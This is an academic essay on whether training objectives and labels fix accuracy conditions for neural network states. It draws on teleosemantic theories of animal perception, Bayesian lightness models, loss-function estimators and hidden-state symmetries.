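# Training objectives and labels as a source of correctness conditions for neural network states

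## What makes a state accurate or inaccurate, and what settles this for animals?

Psychologists describe brains as having internal states that represent things, such as the colour of a surface or the distance to an obstacle, and machine-learning researchers describe artificial neural networks in much the same way. Such a state can be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers of mind have long asked where this standard comes from, since nothing in the physics of a nerve cell makes one pattern of firing a mistake and another a success. For animals, most answers appeal to the environment in which the species evolved and to what its organs evolved to do. An artificial network did not evolve, but it was trained with a formula that scored its outputs, often against answers that people had supplied. Whether training can set a standard of accuracy for a network depends on how evolution sets one for animals.

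### One patch of light

The light that reaches the eye from a sheet of paper depends on two things at once: how much light falls on the paper, and what proportion of it the paper sends back. That proportion is the paper's reflectance. In the vocabulary of *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, luminance is the intensity of the light that arrives at the eye, and lightness is the reflectance that a person perceives the surface to have. To a first approximation, as *Perception and Reality* sets out, luminance (L) is the product of illumination (I) and reflectance (R):

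L = I × R

The eye receives L, and the equation does not determine I or R from it. A white sheet that reflects 90 per cent of the light falling on it, in shade with an illumination of 30 arbitrary units, sends 27 units to the eye. A dark grey card that reflects 9 per cent, in light ten times as strong, also sends 27. People still usually see white paper as white and grey card as grey. *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions about lighting and reflectance* (Murray, 2020) treats this as a computational problem that any visual system, biological or artificial, must solve, because the light at the retina is so ambiguous about the surface. Lightness constancy is an example of perceptual constancy, the ability to respond to a property of a surface as the same while the light from the surface varies.

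Suppose that on a bright day someone glances at the grey card and sees it as white. The content of the visual state is what the state represents, in this case that the patch has a high reflectance. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, treats a content as something that picks out a condition on the world. That condition is the state's correctness condition, which philosophers also call an accuracy or veridicality condition. The state is accurate only if the patch has a high reflectance, and it has a low one, so the state misrepresents the card. In front of the white sheet, the same type of state would have been accurate, with the same correctness condition. Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, requires theories of perception to allow one type of state to be accurate on one occasion and inaccurate on another.

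Reflectance is a distal property, meaning a property of a thing in the world. The light on the retina is the proximal input, the signal that the visual system receives. In the example, the retina correctly registered the 27 units of light that reached it, and the mistake was about the card's reflectance.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to produce. Murray showed 20 people small printed patterns, each with two marked patches of equal reflectance under even light, and asked which patch had the lighter shade of grey ink. For eight of the patterns, people chose the patch Murray had predicted from the literature on illusions significantly more often than chance. A photometer was used to calibrate the ink, but those answers are wrong because the ink in the two patches was the same shade.

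### What the Bayesian account states and what it takes for granted

Vision scientists often describe the estimate of reflectance with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For the patch of paper it reads:

p(R, I | L) = p(L | R, I) × p(R, I) / p(L)

On the right side, the prior, p(R, I), is the probability of each combination of reflectance and illumination before any light arrives. The likelihood, p(L | R, I), is the probability of the observed luminance given a particular combination. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The left side is the posterior, the probability of each combination given the observed luminance. The posterior is a distribution, but a person sees one shade of grey, so the model also needs an estimator, a rule that turns the distribution into a single estimate.

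In a toy version, the environment contains only two combinations, the shaded white sheet and the brightly lit grey card, and the first occurs three times as often as the second. Both predict a luminance of 27, so the likelihood does not favour either, and the posterior equals the prior, with 75 per cent for the sheet and 25 per cent for the card. An estimator that picks the most probable value gives a reflectance of 0.90 and is exactly right most often. One that takes the average gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.09, or about 0.70, and has the smallest expected squared error. Which is better depends on how much different errors matter, but in either case the estimate has to match the reflectance of the surface in front of the viewer.

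The environment's statistics enter through the prior. Murray, for example, assumes that reflectances mostly lie between 3 and 90 per cent, that dim light is more probable than bright light, and that shadow edges tend to be straighter than the edges of painted or printed regions. Murray calls these assumptions tentative, and chose them because they seemed simple and reasonable or because earlier research suggested them. Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, instead took their prior directly from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes, which record the distance to the nearest surface at each angle above the horizontal. On average that distance is greatest straight ahead and shrinks as the gaze rises.

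Kemp and colleagues then asked what this prior implies for someone standing outdoors on a dark night, watching the beams of a lighthouse behind her sweep overhead. Darkness removes the usual cues to depth, so in their main model the likelihood is flat and the estimate is the average distance in the prior. That average is far too short for the remote parts of a beam. The model therefore predicts that a level beam will seem to bend towards the ground, and that the sweeping beams will seem to come from a second lighthouse in front of the observer. Visitors to one Australian island report this second illusion. For a lighthouse 30 metres high, it should begin when the observer is about 67 metres in front of the tower, and Kemp and colleagues found support for this in a virtual reality experiment. The figure is sensitive to the modelling choices (a different estimator gives 54 metres, a different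 likelihood 120).

In the lighthouse case, the observer's estimate is the one the theory prescribes given the prior and the lack of evidence, but it is still wrong, often by a wide margin. Accuracy therefore cannot consist in being a good estimate given past statistics. Those statistics explain why the observer's visual system settles on one distance rather than another, while the beam's real position determines whether that distance is correct.

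The Bayesian account also takes for granted the scientist's decision that the unknown quantity is distance, or reflectance. That decision is usually well motivated, but the equations don't determine it, because an equally good calculation could use some other quantity that correlates with reflectance in the scenes the animal has met. Explaining why the animal's state is about reflectance requires a theory of content.

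### Why causes and correlations are not enough

The theory that a state represents whatever causes it fails because it implies that no state is ever inaccurate. Karen Neander, a philosopher who defended one of the accounts below, calls it the crude causal theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. She gives the example of someone who glimpses a scrap of paper blowing down a street and mistakes it for a cat. If the person's state represents whatever causes it, then paper is among the things it represents, and the state was accurate.

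In the standard example, a frog snaps at flies and also at pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. Intuitively, its visual state means "fly" and the pellet fools it. But flies and pellets both cause the state, so its causes alone don't rule out the meaning "fly or pellet", on which the frog is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in its modern form. Defining meaning by correlation instead of causation makes the problem worse, as Altschul points out, because the state correlates better with the presence of a fly or a pellet than with the presence of a fly.

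A second difficulty, the distality problem, is to explain why a visual state represents a distant object and not a link in the causal chain closer to the brain. When you look at a chair across the room, the chair reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes activity in the brain. The visual state carries information about every link, and usually more reliable information about those closer to the brain. Yet you see a solid object a few steps away, not a stream of light or a pattern of retinal firing. Neander remarks that if you saw the light or the firing, you would not try to walk over and sit on it.

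In both cases, the unwanted reading makes the state count as correct when it should count as an error. A frog's state that means "fly or pellet" is right about pellets, and a visual state about retinal light would have been right about the 27 units from the grey card. A theory of content therefore has to do more than find something that reliably correlates with the state. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that even recent informational theories have not fully solved the problem of error and still assign contents at the wrong point in the causal chain from object to state.

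### Functions, and Neander's toad

Teleosemantic theories hold that functions help to determine content. Functions are attractive for this purpose because they already come with a distinction between doing well and doing badly. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Millikan also stresses, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, that a device can have a function it cannot perform.

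Most teleosemanticists hold an etiological theory of functions, on which an item's function is whatever past items of its type did that explains why such items are there now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive, so only the pumping is the heart's function. "Function" in this sense is a fact about history and implies no judgment that hearts ought to pump. If the theory is to explain how representation arises at all, functions also can't depend on anyone's intentions. A designer's plans can give a computer's trackpad its function, but those plans are already about something, so a theory that relied on them would presuppose representation. Natural selection can produce functions without intentions, and several philosophers hold that learning can too, among them Fred Dretske, who argued that a state can acquire a function through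 conditioning.

On Neander's own, informational version, what a state represents depends on what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Her main case is the toad, which hunts by turning towards and snapping at small, elongated things that crawl lengthwise. T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire when something with this worm-like shape and motion crosses its view. Ancestral toads whose cells fired in response to such things caught more food than toads whose cells did not. On Neander's account, the cells therefore have the function of responding to that configuration of size, shape and motion, and their firing represents that configuration.

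She excludes "toad food" as the content because nutritional value does not causally affect the toad's visual system; a worm with no nutrients in it would set off the same response. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestors had, and no ancestor was sensitive to nutritional value. Worm-like things were often nutritious, which explains why the response was useful, but on this account their nutritional value is not part of the content. The exclusion depends on reading "respond to" causally. If the cells' function were only to covary with something, they would also have the function of covarying with prey, and "toad food" would again be a candidate for the content.

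The toad's ancestors also responded to light, since that is how anything visible has its effect. To secure a distal content Neander adds a condition on means and ends. A state R represents the distal feature C, and not the nearer link, if:

- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
- where selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer link, this was because responding to the nearer link was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

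In the white sheet example, the visual system responds to the sheet's reflectance by responding to the light from it, and not the other way round. This asymmetry makes reflectance, rather than the light, what the system's state represents, provided that selection favoured the system partly for responding to reflectance.

A common worry is that a content as undemanding as "small, elongated and moving" gives the animal too few ways to be wrong. Neander answers with the example of the frog, whose visual state on her theory means roughly "small, dark and moving". Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Their visual states then misrepresent large things as small. Her theory does imply, however, that a healthy frog makes no visual mistake when it snaps at a pellet, because the pellet is small, dark and moving, even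 though it isn't food.

### Millikan and the users of a state

Ruth Millikan explains what a state means by what uses it and what had to be true in the world for that use to succeed in the normal way. The frog's visual system produces a state, and the mechanisms that control its tongue consume it. In the past, those mechanisms helped frogs survive when there was food where the tongue struck. The consumer's success depends on food being there, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there is frog food there. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

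According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), if a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is some end E, then R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E. He applies this to vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one kind of alarm call, look up when they hear a second, and look down when they hear a third. Looking up helps when there is an eagle, so the second call means "eagle", whatever prompted the monkey that gave it. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe the honeybee's dance in similar terms. The bees that watch it need to reach food or a nest site, and this need determines what the dance has to correspond to.

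Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to mark a special meaning. As Bergman explains, a Normal condition is one of the same type as those that held when ancestors succeeded and that help to explain why they did, regardless of how often such conditions occur. On this theory, a state can therefore be wrong most of the time. Papineau illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which nearly all vervet "eagle" calls follow the sight of clouds and aeroplanes. Calling at every shadow could still benefit the monkeys, since a needless glance upward takes little effort and missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", because only the calls given when there was an eagle ever brought the monkeys any benefit.

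An animal can also succeed by luck. A thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way. Drinking from the pool ends its thirst, but Papineau denies that the belief about the stream performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream.

Appealing to a state's consumers seems to explain why the frog's state represents the fly rather than the light or the retinal image, since only the fly feeds the frog. Neander doubts that this is enough. A frog cannot normally catch a fly unless the fly reflects light and the light forms an image, so these were also conditions of past success, as were oxygen and gravity. Millikan replies to the point about oxygen and gravity that a condition can enter a state's content only if it varies with the state, according to some rule that maps one onto the other, and oxygen is always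 there. This reply does not obviously exclude light and retinal images, which do vary with the state. Another objection is that the theory makes contents too specific. A diseased fly would not have helped the frog either, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food".

An example from the philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement with Neander. He described imaginary creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy the sight of red, and it draws them up a hill each morning, out of reach of predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favoured the mutation only because hilltops were safe. The kimu have never learned to recognise the predators, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. On Millikan's theory the state means roughly "fewer predators this way", a result she accepts, whereas on Neander's it means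 "red", because the mechanism responds to red.

Pietroski thought the first verdict absurd. Millikan can fairly ask in return how an animal could ever represent something as food if its states can represent only what triggers its senses. The two theories may suit different kinds of state. Neander's fits early vision better, because vision scientists explain what an animal sees by first assigning it states about visible surfaces, as in the lightness models. A signal whose only role is to release one piece of behaviour is closer to what Millikan has in mind.

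### Burge on constancies and the home environment

Tyler Burge also ties content to history, but he does not reduce it to biological function, and he distinguishes accuracy from practical success. His account relies heavily on patterns of causal relations with the surroundings, which the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) describes as constitutive, in that they help determine which specific perceptual states a creature has. The creature need not know or represent these patterns, which is one reason Burge can attribute perception to infants and many animals. The relevant surroundings, which he calls the home environment, are those in which the capacity took shape, perhaps in distant ancestors.

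Perception in Burge's sense begins with constancies, as when a creature responds in the same way to a surface while the light from it changes. The light alone doesn't explain that response, so the explanation has to mention the surface. A plant's response to light is not a perception in this sense. One could assign it a correctness condition, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity* reports Burge's view that such conditions are trivial, because they add nothing to an explanation in terms of what strikes the plant's surface.

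Altschul reconstructs how this works for lightness. A sudden step in luminance across the retina may come from a change in the surface, such as spilled ink, or from a change in the lighting, such as the edge of a shadow. The visual system relies on regularities to tell the two apart. Fuzzy edges, differences in depth between the two sides, and steps in intensity of more than ten to one all tend to go with shadows. These cues work because the home environment contains such regularities, and they fail where the regularities are absent. For example, a spotlight with an unusually crisp rim makes a viewer misperceive the pavement as changing material or colour at the rim.

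Constancy gives Burge a direct answer to the distality problem. The state cannot represent light rays, since it stays the same while the light varies. For the frog, he appeals to the content that biological and psychological explanations of its behaviour require, which he takes to be something like "moving body of such and such a size and shape". Altschul thinks this leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. A carefully placed row of stationary objects could look to the frog like one moving body, and it is unclear why the frog's state does not mean "moving body, or row of stationary bodies placed just so", since the frog would fare no worse under that description.

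Altschul's own answer on Burge's behalf uses two perceivers who are exact duplicates. Fred's ancestors evolved in a world like ours, where sharp edges go with changes in a surface. Twin Fred's evolved where light behaves differently and sharp edges go with shadows. Someone moves Twin Fred to Fred's side without his noticing, and both look at a pavement with a puddle on it. The same sharp edge falls on both retinas. Fred correctly sees a change in the surface, while Twin Fred mistakenly sees an even surface in shadow, because sharp edges went with shadows where his visual system took shape. On the disjunctive reading, Twin Fred's state means "an even surface, or else a stray change in the surface". The puddle is such a change, so he would be right too, and the two men would no longer differ in accuracy. Burge's theory requires that difference, so it rules out the disjunctive reading.

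The argument is only as strong as the judgment that Twin Fred is mistaken, and someone who doubts that content depends on ancestral surroundings will not share that judgment. Altschul claims only that disjunctive contents and Burge's theory are incompatible. But the case shows how a history can support one reading over another, by favouring causes that were part of a regular pattern and helped to shape the system over accidental ones.

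When an experimenter flicks a pellet past a frog, the frog has made an error if Millikan is right and has seen accurately if Neander or Burge is. Observing the frog's brain at that moment would not settle the matter, since none of them disputes what the cells are doing. They disagree about which part of the past determines what the frog's state represents. Bergman suggests that teleosemanticists could accept some of this indeterminacy, so that a state might have a short list of candidate contents instead of a single content. He adds that the list would still exclude most conceivable contents. For the frog, "small dark moving thing" and "food" might both stay on the list.

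All three theorists agree that two physically identical creatures could differ in what their states represent because their histories differ. That agreement makes the comparison with artificial networks more than a loose analogy, since a network is also the product of a history, and its developers can keep complete records of it.

### A network, and two questions about it

An artificial neural network is a large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose an engineer wants a network to output the reflectance of a marked patch in a photograph. The list of pixel values is the network's proximal input, as the light on the retina is the eye's. The network multiplies these values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results in many combinations, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list is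 a hidden state, a pattern of activity between input and output. Each further layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's list, with its own weights and its own hidden state, until the last layer produces the output, here a single number such as 0.60.

At the start the weights are random and so, in effect, are the outputs. Training changes that. The engineer collects many photographs and attaches to each a label, the answer that the network should give. A person might supply the label by judging the photograph, an instrument by measuring the surface, or a graphics program by recording the reflectance it used to draw the scene. A loss function then scores each output against its label. A common choice is the squared difference. For an output ŷ and a label y:

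loss = (ŷ − y)²

If the network outputs 0.60 and the label is 0.90, the loss is 0.09. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

After one such step, the output for this photograph might be 0.63 and the loss about 0.07. Training repeats this step over many examples. The loss function scores only the output and has no term for what any hidden state should be. Hidden states change only because the weights that produce them affect the output.

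Many networks learn without external labels. In self-supervised training, the target is a part or a transformation of the data itself. For example, an engineer can cover part of a photograph and train a network to fill in the missing pixel values. Similarly, a language model receives text cut into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, which is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and close to zero if it was nearly one. Neither procedure specifies reflectance, or anything else outside the pixels and the text, as a target. In a third kind of training, a numerical reward for the network's action replaces the label.

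After training, developers usually hold the network's weights fixed and use it on new photographs. The network still produces hidden states and outputs, but there is normally no label to compare the outputs with, and nothing computes a loss. If a standard of accuracy applies to the network's states at this stage, it has to come from something other than a loss computed at the time. An animal is in a similar position, since nothing in a frog's surroundings marks its states as right or wrong when it shoots out its tongue.

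Suppose the trained network is now shown the grey card in bright light and outputs 0.90. Suppose too that one of its hidden states contains a pattern that researchers have found usually accompanies surfaces of high reflectance. Something in the network may have misrepresented the card. Or perhaps the network has only computed an output from its weights, and "mistake" describes only the engineer's disappointment. So we need to ask whether training sets a standard that the network's states can fail to meet, as selection is said to do for a toad's states.

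If it does, the standard might concern the world, in this case the reflectance of the card, or it might concern the data, such as the label that this photograph would have received or the pixels that would have filled a covered patch. When the data are imperfect, an output can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the people who labelled the training photographs regularly mistook brightly lit grey cards for white ones, an output of 0.90 is wrong about the card but right about the label.

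## What does a loss function settle by itself?

During training, the loss function scores every output of the reflectance network, so it is the obvious candidate for a standard of accuracy. To see more easily what it can settle, we will assume for now that each label gives the true reflectance of the marked patch.

### The best output under each loss

Training aims to lower the average loss over all the photographs and labels that might occur, each counted as often as it occurs. Balduzzi (2015), in *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, writes this expected loss as

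R(θ) = E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, θ is the network's weights, f_θ(x) is the output and ℓ is the loss function. E means the average. The engineer has only a finite sample, so the program minimises the average over that sample instead.

Suppose the network is flexible enough to give each photograph its own output. It then reaches the lowest expected loss by giving each photograph x the output a for which this sum is smallest:

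expected loss of a = Σ p(y | x) × ℓ(a, y)

The sum runs over the possible reflectances y. With true labels, p(y | x) is the posterior probability of each reflectance given the photograph. The Bayesian models of vision needed an estimator to turn a posterior into a single estimate. For the network, the loss function does this, because different losses have different best outputs.

A photograph might leave two reflectances possible, 0.2 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.4. Under squared error, the expected loss of an estimate a is 0.6(a − 0.2)² + 0.4(a − 0.8)². Its slope is 2(a − 0.44), so the loss is lowest at 0.44, the posterior mean. For any posterior, the slope is twice the difference between a and the mean, so the mean minimizes the expected loss.

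Absolute error is the distance between the output and the label. Raising an output that lies between 0.2 and 0.8 moves it away from the label with probability 0.6 and towards it with probability 0.4, so the expected loss rises and the best output is 0.2. In general, the best output is the median, the value with half the probability on either side.

Zero-one loss is 0 if the output equals the label and 1 otherwise. Its expected value for an output a is 1 − p(a | x), which is lowest when a is the mode (the most probable value), again 0.2.

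| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.44 | 0.0864 | 0.288 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

The median and mode coincide only because the example is simple. If the reflectance could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the mean would be 0.47, the median 0.5 and the mode 0.2.

Cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss described earlier for language models, applies to any network that outputs a probability for every possible answer. Writing q for the network's distribution and p for the posterior,

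expected loss = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) measures the uncertainty in the posterior, which no output can change. D(p‖q) measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So the best output is the entire posterior, 0.6 for the dark surface and 0.4 for the light one, with an expected loss of 0.673. An even split has an expected loss of 0.693, and an overconfident output of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.984.

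"The best prediction" has no definite meaning without a stated loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, demonstrated this with three simulated forecasters of a volatile daily price. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and predicted the true mean. The pessimist always predicted 0.05 and the optimist always predicted 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist did best when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. The statistician lost on these two measures only because nobody had told her which loss would apply. A fourth forecaster, who knew the loss in advance and adjusted to it, had an absolute error of 0.86.

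The loss also determines how to read an output. An output of 0.44 stands for 0.44 on the reflectance scale because the training program compares it directly with a reflectance. If the program divided the output by 100 before comparing it with the label, the best output for the ambiguous photograph under squared error would be 44. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) states the general rule that re-coding the forecasts and adjusting the loss to match leaves the underlying summary unchanged.

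### Is 0.44 a mistake?

Neither possible surface has a reflectance of 0.44. Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture density networks* that the average of several correct values need not be correct, and that this often matters in inverse problems, where one infers causes from effects. Inferring reflectance from light is an inverse problem.

If the output means that the patch has a reflectance of 0.44, even a perfectly trained network is wrong about every photograph of this kind. But if it means that the expected reflectance, given the photograph, is 0.44, the network is right whichever surface is there. The derivation is the same on both readings, so we can't use it to choose between them.

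One argument for the first reading is that the program compares the output with the reflectance of one patch, never with an expected value. The squared error is 0.0576 if the patch is dark and 0.1296 if it is light, so the error is never zero. The lighthouse illusion also supports this reading, because the estimate the theory prescribed was still wrong about the beam.

Training supports the second reading, because it would push the output away from 0.2 and towards 0.44, even though 0.2 is exactly right for most of these photographs. But the expected value depends on how often dark and light surfaces occur among such photographs, so it is not a property of the patch itself. If the engineer had collected equal numbers of each, the best output for the same patch would have been 0.5. The second reading makes the network right every time only because it takes the output to describe a population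 of photographs instead of this patch.

Accuracy might instead come in degrees. An output of 0.44 would then be about the patch's reflectance and miss it by 0.24 or 0.36, and it would have the smallest expected inaccuracy of any output. This reading fits the procedure better than either all-or-nothing reading, because it explains both why the output is compared with a single patch and why training moves it towards 0.44. However, it assumes that inaccuracy is measured by squared distance. With plain distance, the least inaccurate output is 0.2, and nothing about the surface favours either measure.

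Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs the full conditional distribution. Such a network does not represent the patch as having a reflectance of 0.44. But if it gives the dark surface a probability of 0.6, finding out which surface is there does not show that the output is wrong, because it gave both surfaces some probability. The output would be wrong if dark surfaces made up a proportion other than 0.6 of such cases, which is again a fact about a population.

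### Balduzzi's semantics for trained functions

In an essay he describes as provisional, Balduzzi uses the training objective to define what a representation is. He first defines the meaning of any function's output, whether or not the function is trained, as the set of inputs that produce it. He models this on possible-world semantics, in which the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds where it is true. For the reflectance network, the meaning of an output of 0.90 is the set of photographs for which the network outputs 0.90.

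If the network outputs 0.90 for a photograph of the brightly lit grey card, that photograph belongs to the set by definition, so the output cannot be wrong about it. The definition has the same defect as the crude causal theory, under which a frog's state means whatever causes it. Balduzzi accepts this consequence, saying that the outputs of functions, unlike propositions, are neither true nor false.

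The objective provides a standard of accuracy. On Balduzzi's definition, a function is a representation if it is a local optimum of the objective, which means that no small change to the weights would improve its performance. It represents the ideal function, which does best on the objective among all the functions the network could compute. The more similarly the two functions sort their inputs, the more accurate the representation is.

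Under squared error, the ideal function outputs 0.44 for the ambiguous photograph. A trained network that outputs 0.60 differs from the ideal, which is a kind of error. The ideal function also has outputs for photographs outside the training set, so this standard still applies after training, when the loss is no longer computed.

The standard still compares two functions, and a surface affects it only through the labels. By this standard 0.44 is perfect, but the definition does not determine whether 0.44 is right about the patch. If the labels contained systematic mistakes, the ideal function would reproduce them and still be ideal.

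The requirement of a local optimum is also easy to meet. Training can leave a network with every hidden unit stuck at zero for every photograph. If the network then always outputs the average reflectance, small changes to its weights may not improve it. It can then count as a representation of the ideal function even though it cannot tell white paper from grey card. Balduzzi can call it a poor representation because its loss is high, but that judgment rests on comparing the network with the ideal function, and the fact that training settled at that point adds little.

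### Burge's mismatch, and a loss that measures accuracy

Some philosophers would place more emphasis on the training process itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares how training adjusts weights to lower the loss with how traits evolve under natural selection. If the comparison holds, accounts of representation based on training may face an objection that Burge raised against biological accounts.

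Graham sets out the objection in *The Function of Perception*, quoting Burge. Biological functions are contributions to survival and reproduction, which are practical matters. Accuracy is a relation between a state and what it represents. An animal benefits from the behaviour that the state causes, not from the accuracy itself. Burge therefore sees a "root mismatch" between success in representing and biological success, and concludes that representing accurately is not a biological function.

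Burge's example is an imaginary animal, something like a rabbit, that runs whenever an internal detector fires. Most of the alarms are false, but every sprint keeps the animal strong and agile, so it is more likely to escape when a predator comes. A false alarm misrepresents the surroundings, yet in his view the detector has not failed in any biological function.

Graham replies that the argument would eliminate most functions. A polar bear's white fur matches the snow, which hides the bear from its prey. The fur doesn't itself feed the bear, but matching the snow is one of its functions because it helps to explain how bears survive. Accurate perception can help to explain survival in the same way. The rabbit's detector may have two functions, exercising the animal and indicating danger, and a false alarm performs only the first.

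Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, reaches a similar conclusion from Dretske's theory. Suppose a brain state correlates with some condition and comes to trigger flight, and selection preserves it because fleeing in that condition is useful. On this theory, selection gives the state the functions of causing flight and indicating the condition. Vicente grants Burge that a state can perform one function while failing at the other, but argues that both are biological.

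This reply looks even stronger for the reflectance network. An accurate percept helps an animal only through its behaviour, whereas the network's score depends directly on the distance between its output and the label. If the label gives the true reflectance, the accurate output has the lowest squared error for any one photograph, so the network has no counterpart to the rabbit's useful false alarm.

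Over many photographs the mismatch can return, because the best output then depends on how heavily the loss penalizes each kind of error. Suppose the engineer's employer loses more from underestimates, so the engineer sets the loss at 3 per unit of underestimate and 1 per unit of overestimate. For the ambiguous photograph, an output of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.72, and an output of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36. Training would push the network towards 0.8, although the patch is more likely to be 0.2. Similarly, Papineau's hypothetical vervets call "eagle" at every shadow because a missed eagle may be fatal. So Burge's distinction between accuracy and practical success still applies wherever the loss reflects the practical consequences of errors.

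Even a symmetrical loss measures only agreement with a target. The training program subtracts one stored number from another, and the calculation doesn't involve a card or a lamp. If the label is wrong about the card, the output with the lowest loss is wrong too. Burge's argument is weaker where the targets are true and the loss treats errors evenly, because outputs closer to the truth then have a lower loss. But whether the targets are true depends on whoever or whatever produced them, and the loss function would be the same formula if they were all false. Training on rewards for actions doesn't even compare the output directly with a target, so it is closer to the rabbit's case.

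### Equal loss, different hidden states

A standard for outputs does not automatically extend to the hidden states behind them. Balduzzi extends his definition to single layers by treating them as players in a game that all share the network's loss. A layer counts as a representation if its weights are at a local optimum given the weights of the other layers. This gives a hidden layer the task of passing on something that later layers can use, but many different hidden states would do that equally well.

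In the simplest case, a network has one hidden unit h. One set of weights gives h = 2x and output 0.5h. Another gives h = −10x and output −0.1h. The output equals x in both cases, so every loss function scores the two networks the same. But an input of 3 produces a hidden state of 6 in one network and −30 in the other.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks. These compute a hidden state h = W₁x and an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. For any invertible matrix Q,

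(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so the hidden state changes from h to Qh and the output stays the same. Braun and colleagues also derived the complete set of weights that reach the lowest possible squared error, which allows more freedom still. In one task, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. Among the solutions with the lowest error, they could choose one in which the items' hidden states formed the shape of an elephant. The similarities between those states did not reflect the hierarchy that the network had learned.

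In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found comparable freedom in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They showed that weight changes that leave the output the same for every possible input affect the hidden state by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For example, an added unit whose outgoing weight is zero becomes part of the hidden state but never influences the output. As a result, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their hidden states.

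Some of these differences may not be differences in content. The hidden states 6 and −30 could be the same quantity in two codes, as 0.44 and 44 were. Hidden states also can't vary freely, because a hidden layer has to preserve whatever the output depends on. If the network gives two photographs different outputs, its hidden states for them must differ. But suppose two networks always give the same outputs, and so have the same loss, but one estimates the illumination in its hidden layer and divides the luminance by it, while the other works directly from contrasts at edges. A hidden state in the first network could perhaps be wrong about the illumination, while the second might have no state that concerns illumination.

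In the networks of Braun and colleagues, neither low error on new inputs nor robustness to input noise forces the hidden states to reflect the structure of the task. These results count against inferring from predictive success alone that a network's internal representations correspond to entities in the world. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that these representations must correspond at least approximately, because networks predict new data so well. It bases this on an argument from some philosophers of science, who hold that the predictive success of theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true.

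Requiring robustness to noise in the weights does force this, and so does requiring the weights to be as small as possible. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which a similar requirement singles out one pattern of similarities in nonlinear networks. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, so the hidden states of real networks may be much less arbitrary than the elephant. That makes the argument from success more plausible for those networks. But the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so it can favour one arrangement of hidden states over another without specifying anything in the photograph or the scene that a hidden state has to match.

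## Does training give hidden states functions that they can fail to perform?

Since many hidden states can produce the same outputs, a low loss does not show what any one of them has to match. But the history of training explains why a network came to rely on one state and ignore another. Several philosophers argue that this history gives hidden states functions, much as natural selection gave functions to the cells in the toad's midbrain. A state whose function is to carry information about reflectance could fail to do so at any time, even if no one had a label to compare it with.

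### How learning recruits an indicator

Fred Dretske made an argument of this kind for animals in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). It starts from indication, as when smoke indicates fire or tree rings indicate a tree's age. A state in an animal's brain can indicate something before it influences what the animal does. For example, a young bird might have a state that occurs when a certain kind of butterfly is in view. After the bird eats one and finds it bitter, the state makes the bird turn away. Learning has connected the state to this movement because of what the state indicated. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state, giving it the function of indicating that kind of butterfly. If a harmless moth later sets it off, the state misrepresents the moth.

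Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a similar pair of conditions to language models in a blog post about their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A state must carry information about something, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected it because carrying that information helped the system.

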